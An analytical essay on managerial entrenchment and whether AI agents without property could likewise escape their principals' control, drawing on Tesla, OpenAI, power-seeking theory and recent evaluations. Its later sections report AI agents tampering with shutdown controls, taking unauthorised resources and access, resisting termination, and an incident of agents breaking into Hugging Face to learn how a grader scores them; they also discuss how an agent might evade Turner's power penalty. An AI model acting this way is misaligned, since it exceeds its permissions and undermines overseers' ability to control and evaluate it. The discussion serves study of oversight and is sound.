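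A company can also issue shares with extra votes. Suppose it has 100 million shares. The founder's 10 million carry ten votes each, and the rest carry one. The founder then has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, but bears only 10% of any loss. Among 45 large American companies with two classes of shares in the 1980s, top managers held a median of 57% of the votes and 24% of the claims on profits.

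Villalonga and Amit (2009) found that in large American companies, founding families are the only large shareholders whose votes, on average, exceed their stakes. The families do this mostly through shares with extra votes, agreements with other shareholders, and more board seats than their shares would justify. Pyramids are rare in the United States.

If votes protect managers and a financial stake restrains them, the worst results should come where managers' share of the votes most exceeds their stake. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found this among American companies with two classes of share. Where the gap was wider, chief executives received more pay and more often made acquisitions that hurt shareholders. Investors also put a lower value on each dollar the company held in cash, presumably because they expected managers to waste more of it.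 The votes may not be the whole cause, because founders who most want to indulge themselves may also insist on the widest gap. Still, the pattern is easier to interpret than a comparison of large and small stakes, because it separates the protection managers get from their votes from the financial risk they bear.

### What control is worth

People are willing to pay for votes partly because control brings gains that other shareholders don't receive, such as perquisites, prestige and diverted money. *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* (1988) calls these gains the private benefits of control and distinguishes them from any rise in the value of the company's shares and debt, which benefits all investors.

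Nobody can observe these benefits directly, but share prices give some indication of them. If two shares receive the same dividends and the one with ten votes sells for $53 while the one with a single vote sells for $50, investors are paying $3 for the extra votes. According to *The Voting Premium* (Levit, 2026), studies consistently find that votes sell at a premium on average.

Sales of controlling blocks provide another measure. Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004) studied 393 such sales in 39 countries and compared the price per share paid for the block with the market price just after the announcement. Buyers paid a premium for control that averaged 14% of the value of all the company's shares. National averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil.

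Estimates based on the price of votes are good evidence that control is often valuable to the person who has it, but they can't measure exactly how much he takes from the other shareholders. Levit points out that the premium for extra-vote shares seems to be largest in countries where fights for majority control are rare, although the usual theory attributes it to such fights. At some companies, shares with more votes even sell for less than shares with fewer.

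### Founders who stay too long

A founder may be hard to remove even without extra votes, because he chose many of the directors and employees. He may also be the best person for the job. Morck and colleagues found evidence of both in their 1980 data. Among companies incorporated since 1950, those with a member of the founding family in one of the top two posts had a Q about 0.47 higher than the rest. Among older companies, those with a family member in one of these posts had a Q about 0.15 lower, even after controlling for the size of the board's stake. They also cite a study in which share prices rose after the sudden deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies, but not after the sudden deaths of other chief executives.

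McNabb and Martin (2002), in *Managerial entrenchment and the effectiveness of internal governance mechanisms*, examined companies that were performing badly. Boards were less likely to replace a chief executive who had founded the company. Replacing a founder improved long-term share returns only if he left both the company and the board, perhaps because a founder who stays as a director can still obstruct his successor. However, the founders' companies were less likely to go bankrupt.

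This seems to conflict with Jenter and Lewellen's finding that founders often leave after poor results. Both can be true if many founders leave in ways that look voluntary, which McNabb and Martin's comparison might miss. So the evidence that founders are harder to replace is weaker than the evidence that an old company does worse with the founding family in charge.

### Elon Musk's request for more votes at Tesla

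Managers seldom admit that they want shares in order to keep their jobs, but Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has said so publicly. In July 2025, when he owned about 13% of the company, he told investors he was worried that activist shareholders could easily oust him (Fortune, 2025). He wanted about 25% of the votes before making Tesla a leader in artificial intelligence and robotics. He added that he should not have so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy". In October, he asked whether he could "just be ousted" after building an "enormous robot army", according to The Independent.

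On 6 November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved an award that could give Elon Musk up to 12% more of the company's shares, worth about $1 trillion if the company met every target. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the full award would raise his share of the votes to 28.8%, and that Musk and the board had said its purpose was control, not money. The award passed with 77% of the vote (PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*), although the two largest firms that advise investors on how to vote had opposed it. The board had warned that Musk might leave if it failed, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk's Record $1 Tn Pay Package*.

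The extra votes would make Musk harder to remove. If every shareholder voted, opponents of a chief executive with 13% of the votes would need about 57% of the rest to defeat him, and opponents of one with 28.8% would need about 70%. But Musk won the award before he had those extra votes. Even if all his own shares counted towards the 77%, most of the other votes cast must have been in his favour. The threat of his departure gave him the kind of bargaining power Shleifer and Vishny described, and he used it to ask for more durable protection.

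Musk's position has grown stronger since. A Delaware judge had voided his 2018 pay award as unfair to shareholders, and Tesla then moved its incorporation to Texas, according to Minerva Analytics' *Elon Musk Tesla Shareholders CEO Pay Award*. A higher court has overturned the judge's ruling, according to a commentary summarised in Fortune's *Tesla's vote wasn't about pay*.

In October 2026 the boards of Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, formed special committees to explore a merger (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). The chair of Tesla's pay committee also sits on SpaceX's board (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*). A merger could give Musk 56% of the votes (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*). With that share he could outvote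 all the other shareholders combined, which is far more control than he said in 2025 that he wanted.

Managers can therefore be entrenched even when they own a large stake, since founders can become almost impossible to remove because of their shares. A small stake also does not always entrench a manager, since Taylor found boards least reluctant to dismiss managers at the largest companies, where managers own the smallest stakes.

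## The 2023 removal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Altman seems to have had unusually little formal protection, since he held no shares directly and the directors had full legal power to dismiss him.

### What Altman owned and who could dismiss him

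OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so nobody could buy control of it. In 2019 it set up for-profit subsidiaries to raise money and gave investors and employees equity in them, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organization. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, which OpenAI advised them to view "in the spirit of a donation". They had no formal say in who ran the company. Most of the directors were independent, and OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced Altman's dismissal that the independent directors held no equity.

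Altman confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2023 he had told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning this interest, and an opposing lawyer challenged him about it at the trial (The Mendocino Voice). The interest gave him some financial reason to want OpenAI to succeed, but no votes he could use to keep his job.

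Some of his colleagues held large stakes in the company. The Miami Herald reported from the same trial that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a stake worth close to $30 billion, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, had one worth about $7 billion.

### Five days in November

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on the board in 2023. The other directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

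On Friday 17 November the board removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

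Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was central to negotiations to bring Altman back. Murati also supported his return, and on Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department and assured OpenAI's employees that it would have jobs for all of them. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of the roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. They threatened to move to Microsoft if the board refused.

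On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and OpenAI announced it the next day (DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023)). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024. In a message to staff published by OpenAI on 29 November, he wrote that the company had not lost any employees and that Microsoft had been ready to take them all. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer position on the board, which it later gave up because of antitrust concerns.

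### Why the dismissal did not hold

The employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and after the dismissal investors began pulling out and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier valuation was now worth about $2.8 million.

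Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable, because they could leave and still have jobs. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, a substantial part of it apparently in cloud computing credits, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that losing access to those servers would effectively paralyse the company. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could take over most of what made OpenAI valuable by hiring its employees. It also had good reason to want the matter settled, since its share price had fallen on the news.

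The board had no replacement who would support its decision. OpenAI had capable managers, and Altman wrote that his team was "clearly ready to run the company without me." But a good deputy makes a chief executive easier to replace only if the deputy is willing to take the job against his wishes, and Murati wanted Altman back. Shear would not defend a dismissal that nobody had explained to him.

The directors also weakened their own position. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. The dismissal might have lasted if they had moved more slowly, explained it more fully and chosen a successor who had agreed to stay.

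### Shares or the freedom to leave

Legal scholars disagree about which of these pressures mattered most. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, the law professor Tallarita (2023) argues mainly that Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Employees who left could have used the same knowledge at Microsoft, free of the rules that bound only OpenAI. He also doubts that tighter rules would have helped much, because a company that firmly ruled out profit would struggle to raise money against rivals that left the question vague. Matteo Gatti summarised the paper's lessons in a 2024 review for Jotwell.

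The *Harvard Law Review* chapter puts more weight on the employees' shares. It coins the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold valuable equity and also provide something the company can't do without. They can bring the company to a halt, while ordinary shareholders can sell or sue. On this account, OpenAI carefully protected its board from shareholders but gave the same profit motive to superstakeholders, who had far more leverage.

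Tallarita's argument implies that even employees without shares could have forced the board to give in once Microsoft had offered them jobs. The chapter implies instead that paying employees differently might have prevented the revolt. It suggests shares that depend on meeting safety goals, or special debt that becomes costly if the company abandons its mission, which would let the company pay employees in cash instead of shares. Tallarita prefers to keep the profit motive and choose directors with more varied views and more time for the job. Both conclude that governments will have to deal with the gravest risks from AI.

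The evidence for Tallarita's explanation is stronger, because Altman confirmed that Microsoft was ready to hire everyone. Nobody has shown that the employees signed the letter mainly for the money, and the chapter presents that idea as speculation. The employees may have admired Altman, or distrusted directors who wouldn't explain themselves. According to the chapter, employees on a plain salary would prefer stability to risky profits, but in November 2023 bringing Altman back was also the quickest way to restore stability. Equity also didn't guarantee loyalty to Altman. Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, although he presumably already held much of the stake that was later worth $7 billion.

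### Whether the board had good reason

A chief executive is not entrenched if he keeps his job because he is good at it, so it matters whether Altman deserved to be removed. Toner later said the directors wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". The new board had Taylor and Summers oversee an investigation by WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

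According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the inquiry, had joined the board in the same settlement that brought Altman back, which is a reason for some caution about the inquiry.

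More evidence came out when Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued Altman and the company, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Among other things, he wanted the court to remove Altman from the board. Toner and McCauley testified about the decision to dismiss him (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). According to The Mendocino Voice, they, Sutskever and Murati testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was unaware of what they had said but disagreed.

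The court never decided who was right about this. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed them (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*). The testimony still makes the board's complaint considerably more credible than it looked in 2023, when the directors offered little explanation. Murati's testimony carries particular weight because she had worked to bring Altman back.

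### How much one case can prove

Altman's return shows that a board with full legal power can't always get rid of a manager who owns no shares, but it doesn't show how often such boards fail. Researchers find that boards dismiss at least 2 or 3% of chief executives a year, and those dismissals normally stand. OpenAI had employees with very rare skills, a share sale in progress and an investor willing to hire the whole company. Since all of these were present at once, nobody can tell which would have been enough alone to bring Altman back.

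Altman's leverage came largely from property that others owned. OpenAI's employees held the shares, and Microsoft had the money and computers, so the case does not show that ownership is unimportant. There is no evidence that Altman deliberately made himself hard to replace, as managers do in Shleifer and Vishny's theory of manager-specific investment.

### Who can remove Altman now

OpenAI reorganised on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned 47%.

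The nonprofit's board used to control the business directly. OpenAI Group now has its own board, and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by choosing its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the Foundation's sole power to appoint them and its power to remove them. If Group's directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace them with people who would.

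Shareholders also gained a limited power they did not have in 2023. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the change, explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which meant two of the seven directors on Group's first board. If the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Like a staggered board, these rules make it very hard for outsiders to take over quickly.

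The Foundation's power depends on directors who are willing to use it. Altman sits on both boards, as did every other Foundation director at the time of the reorganisation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. However, Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance.

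The agreement with California required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

Altman still has no direct stake in OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported in October that he had explained his lack of equity to *Vanity Fair*. Employees and Microsoft still hold large stakes, so a board that tried to dismiss him again could face much the same opposition as in 2023. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its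 power over the board after a listing.

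## The argument that AI agents without property will stay weak

Altman kept his job at OpenAI because of property that belonged to other people. Some people hope that something similar could not happen with an AI agent that owns nothing.

The strongest form of the argument is that people could delegate a great deal of valuable work to AI agents without the agents ever building up lasting power, because the agents would own nothing. An agent could run a purchasing department or manage investments with its principal's money and in its principal's name. It would have no salary, shares or bank account. When the job ended, its passwords would stop working and everything it had bought would belong to the principal. A human manager leaves a job with savings and perhaps severance pay, but the agent would start its next job with nothing.

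Nobody seems to make this whole argument. It is assembled here from parts that different writers hold, some of whom would reject the conclusion:

- The law professor Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a warning by Matthew Oliver that programming an AI system to care about its own resources would create conflicts of interest whenever it worked for someone else. This is a reason to give it none.
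- The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, observes that AI systems paid for their work might save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, depending on the "market and property setup". If so, lawmakers could prevent this by denying them property.
- Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that an AI agent needs money, energy and above all computing power, whatever its goal. An agent that could not own these would depend on someone who could.

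Corporate theory predicts the opposite for people. In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager's stake in the company restrains him, so a manager with no shares is the worst case. An AI agent with no stake would be safer than such a manager only if its aims did not conflict with its principal's. The hope that such an agent will be safe therefore depends at least as much on its aims as on what it owns.

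### Owning money and directing it

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not one owns the means. Suppose AI agents direct $1 trillion of spending a year for their principals and keep 1% of it as income. If they invest that $10 billion a year at 7%, they will own about $945 billion after 30 years. A ban on ownership would prevent this, but the agents would still direct $1 trillion every year, which is more than they would have owned after 30 years of saving.

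How much power AI agents gain from controlling property they don't own depends on the terms. An agent that can only order hospital scanners from an approved list has little power, even with a large budget. An agent that can choose suppliers, hire contractors and rent computers has far more. It also matters whether the principal can still say no. Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that one party's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each can get any pizza they like. Their power conflicts only when they want different things and stop giving way.

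Arbel and colleagues propose writing the separation of ownership and control into law through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The law would recognise only actions that carried the certificate. Every action could then be traced to a human owner, and if the A-corp caused harm, a court could take its assets.

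Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to guard these assets because the managers need them to pursue their goals. This need may make them responsive to fines, as intended. It also means that an AI system with no legal title to anything would have strong reasons to keep control of a company's resources.

### Penalising power instead of property

The researcher Alex Turner has tried to limit power directly. His method, attainable utility preservation, starts from the fact that designers can rarely write down everything they care about. They might tell a robot to cross a room and forget to mention the vase in its way. Turner's method gives the agent its task and subtracts a penalty for changing what it could achieve if it had other goals. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the best result it could expect if it pursued that goal from its present position. The agent chooses the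 action with the highest value of

task score − λ × change in attainable utility

The change is measured against doing nothing and averaged over a set of other goals. The designers choose λ, the weight on the penalty.

On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described a test in which an agent could reach its target faster by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route, although nobody had specified that the box mattered. The other goals were random, and in later work with larger simulated environments, a single random goal was enough.

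The original method penalised any change in ability, including a loss. Turner later proposed penalising only increases, and measuring only the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, because an agent seeks power mainly to improve that ability.

An invented example shows how this differs from a ban on ownership. A purchasing agent can spend $10,000 without approval, and its principal offers to raise the limit to $10 million if the agent asks. The agent could also break into the finance system and direct $1 billion. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the money it can direct adds one unit to its attainable utility. The higher limit would then add three units, and the break-in would add five.

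| Action | Property gained | Task score | Rise in ability | Result if λ = 0.5 | Result if λ = 2 | Result if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $10,000 limit | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask for the $10 million limit | None | 10 | 3 | 8.5 | 4 | −2 |
| Break into the finance system | None | 12 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | −8 |

A ban on ownership doesn't distinguish between these actions, because the agent owns nothing in any of them. The penalty does, but only if λ is set well. The agent turns down authority that its principal wants it to have when λ is 4, and breaks into the finance system when λ is 0.5. Any value between 1 and 3 works in this example, but the designers would have to find that range without knowing every dangerous option.

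Turner suggested starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. By the time of the interview he had become less hopeful, partly because companies would compete to get more work out of their agents. In this example, a company that kept lowering λ would gain nothing between 3 and 1, and just below 1 the break-in would occur. He also noted that the method does not address inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers wrote down.

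The comparison with doing nothing also misses some gains in power. If the principal raises the limit without being asked, the agent would have the $10 million even if it did nothing, so it incurs no penalty for its new power. An agent might also keep its measured ability low by restricting its own future actions and building a second system to act for it. It could then hold power through other systems, much as the Van Sweringen brothers controlled railroads through a chain of companies.

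### Whether power is useful for most goals

An agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. More money, information and computing power would help it achieve almost any final goal, and so would staying switched on. AI theorists call these convergent instrumental goals. Shleifer and Vishny's account of entrenchment has the same structure, since being hard to replace helps a manager whatever he wants.

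Tarsney, a philosopher, makes the claim precise by saying that one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers a larger set of outcomes to choose from. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and we know nothing about the agent's goals, so each is equally likely to be its favourite. One position lets the agent choose freely among nine of the outcomes, and the other always leads to the tenth. The agent will prefer the first position nine times out of ten.

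Other philosophers had doubted that anyone had established the general claim. According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent but doesn't think power is among them. David Thorstad argued that several mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not show what their creators claim. Tarsney agrees that those theorems rest on narrow assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings. He defends a more general version but proves that it has a serious limit.

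Some positions, however, can't be ranked by power. In the example with ten outcomes, suppose one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25% instead of 11%. We can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

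Tarsney concludes that the claim is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It is much less predictive when many others hold power and seeking more is risky. He notes that pursuing power can then mean giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet and carefree life. Protected managers often seem to prefer that kind of life to more power.

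He also doesn't assume that real AI systems will have random goals. Their developers may succeed in giving them goals that make power unattractive, or an aversion to seeking it. So the usefulness of power is a good reason not to assume that an agent will be content with its authority, but a poor guide to how often a purchasing agent will try to exceed its budget.

### How much agents would gain from their principals

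AI agents might gain wealth and influence through agency rents, like the extra pay a manager gets for being hard to replace. If AI agents could collect only small rents, one might expect them to stay weak even if they were allowed to own property.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears a gradual loss of control. In his scenario, AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints instead of crime. Some systems also come to seek influence, and these spread because they do well by whatever standard people use to judge them. Eventually people depend on so many of these systems that society could not recover if they all failed together.

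Hanson replies that nothing in the large literature on agency problems supports such a disaster. He thinks it plausible that losses grow in proportion to the work, so that if agents do twice as much, principals lose about twice as much to agency problems but also gain twice as much. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents in these models tend to be modest. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

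Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. He worries about what AI systems later do with the influence they gain, and about people's share of influence over the future as well as their wealth. If the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the part that people effectively control falls from all of it to a fifth, people control 200, twice as much as before, but AI systems control 800. Christiano also thought the young monarch could be worse off if a neighbouring kingdom acquired cleverer advisers, because the child would have to defer more and more to his own advisers to keep up.

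In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the economic models could settle the argument, and concluded that the models support neither side. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Because of the second assumption, these models can't show how likely an agent is to do something its principal never thought of.

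Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in a model's assumptions can completely change its results. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor. Competition reduces them, and developers can copy an AI system far more easily than train another human expert. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rents, but weakened this to "could" after a reader pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets none.

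Hanson disputes that the gap in ability matters that much. He says that agents don't earn huge rents in models with less rational principals either, and that anyone who expects huge rents should build a model that produces them. That is a fair challenge, but two papers are weak evidence for either view. His argument is also more reassuring about how much principals lose than about who ends up making the decisions.

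A ban on ownership wouldn't necessarily remove rents. A chief executive can enjoy a company jet without owning it, and an AI agent could likewise gain extra computing time, wider permissions or a longer assignment.

### Remedies that depend on the agent's interests

Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents work badly on AI agents. Paying a manager in shares works only because he wants money. An AI agent does not value money by default, so a bonus would not motivate it. Its mistakes may also come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and better incentives would not prevent those. For example, a customer service agent may invent a company policy when it gets an unfamiliar question.

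AI agents are hard to monitor because they may act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. They may also hand parts of a job to other agents, which makes it harder to establish who did what. Other AI systems could monitor them, but Kolt warns that those systems may have the same faults and that people may trust them too much.

Enforcement has a similar problem. Fines and prison deter people who value money and freedom. A principal can dismiss an agent by switching it off, but this may be very disruptive if the agent is in the middle of important work, and a capable agent might resist. Designers could make agents care about their own money or freedom so that penalties would work, but Kolt thinks this could backfire, because an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

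Kolt's analysis supports part of the hope, since an agent with no interest in money lacks one of the main motives managers have for misusing it. But principals also lose the remedies that depend on that motive, so they would have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do and checking its work.

Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, is more optimistic about borrowing from companies. He argues that corporate scholars have worked on the alignment problem for a century under the name of agency costs. He applied one of their solutions, multi-tier governance, to AI systems and found that it improved both control and performance compared with a single agent. Multi-tier governance resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of proposals from approval and, like that separation, should work only if the upper tier is independent of the lower one.

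### The case for giving AI systems property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that advanced AI systems would be safer if they could own property, make contracts and sue people who wronged them. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the hope that AI agents without property will stay weak.

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals differ somewhat from people's. Under present law, a company owns such a system and can switch it off or reprogram it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better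 off at peace.

Peace is better because conflict is wasteful. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. But neither can trust the other to keep such a large bargain, because a successful attack would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

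Small contracts are easier to trust. People might, for example, provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each contract would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace. If AI systems owned property, the law could also punish them by taking it away. Salib and Goldstein think no further penalty could deter an AI system that owns nothing and already expects to be switched off. On this view, denying AI systems property makes them harder to control.

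One objection to giving AI systems property rights is that they could use their wealth to become powerful enough to attack people. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to very weak systems, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which would have no need to trade. They argue that conflict between people and systems of intermediate strength is almost certain without rights, so granting rights can only delay or prevent it. They accept that a delay could make things worse if a system used the time to become overwhelmingly strong. They would therefore forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves freely.

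Much of this conclusion comes from the assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights, in which case granting rights can hardly make it more likely. If people could control AI agents for a long time without granting them property, the case for taking that risk would be much weaker. Even with rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first.

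Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it can own property, it can buy or manufacture them openly, while theft or fraud might get it shut down. Steven Byrnes objected that an AI system with conflicting goals will look for ways around whatever rule people set. Even if it may own property, it will consider how to start a pandemic without being caught if a pandemic would bring it more paperclips. Barnett replied that good laws could still make cooperation the better choice for most such systems.

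Byrnes's objection applies equally to a ban on ownership. An AI agent could try to get around such a ban by having a person hold assets for it. Salib and Goldstein themselves point out that a reasonably capable system could seek power without any legal rights, by persuading people to help it, promising them something in return or copying itself across the internet.

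## Which causes of entrenchment AI agents share with managers

Managers usually become entrenched for several reasons at once. They want something the shareholders don't, they know more than the board, they control the company's money, they are expensive to replace, and they have some influence over the people who could dismiss them. None of these requires owning a large share of the company, so all of them could in principle apply to an AI agent that owns no property.

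| Cause | Managers | AI agents, on the evidence of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims that differ from the principal's | Pay, prestige, an easier life | Mostly finishing the task, sometimes against instructions |
| Better information than the overseer | Know the business better than the board | Yes, though overseers can often read their reasoning |
| Resources to redirect | The company's cash and staff | Whatever accounts and computers they can reach |
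| High replacement cost | Special skills and personal promises | Low for one copy, possibly high for a whole model |
| Influence over removal | Help to choose the directors | Refusals and self-serving advice, mostly in staged tests |

### Aims that differ from the principal's

Managers have their own interests in salary, career and comfort. An AI agent has none of these, but its developers can't be sure what aims its training has produced instead. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. Designers can't specify in advance everything they want to reward, and nobody can yet determine a system's aims by inspecting its workings.

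Researchers therefore give agents a job and watch what they do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an approved route and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or tampering with the shutdown controls. Each model did eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

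The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models from Google accounted for two-thirds of the cases, at about 17% of their runs each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rate depended heavily on whether the shortcut was useful:

| Version of the task | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 1.9% |
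| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

A manager who enjoyed controlling a bigger budget would take the money even if he didn't need it, but these models almost never did. In most cases that a later review confirmed, the model had tried the approved route first.

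Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found much the same with seven AI models that worked as system administrators. Across 2,800 tasks, the researchers looked for models that gave themselves unnecessary access, hoarded resources, resisted shutdown or hid what they were doing. After human checks, the rate of such behaviour ranged from zero to 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but part of it probably reflects confusion, because the model often started later tasks on its list before anyone had asked it to.

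In half of the runs, Azarm and colleagues also warned the models that they would be terminated if they failed too many tasks. Before the human checks, the rate of overreach was 2.1% without this threat and 1.6% with it. Difficulty mattered more, as models overreached in 1% of tasks that took them five steps or fewer and in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20.

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents that began the collaboration had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so the incident resembles a much larger version of the tests with a blocked route. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks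 to gather information for the others, which a manager protecting his job would be unlikely to do.

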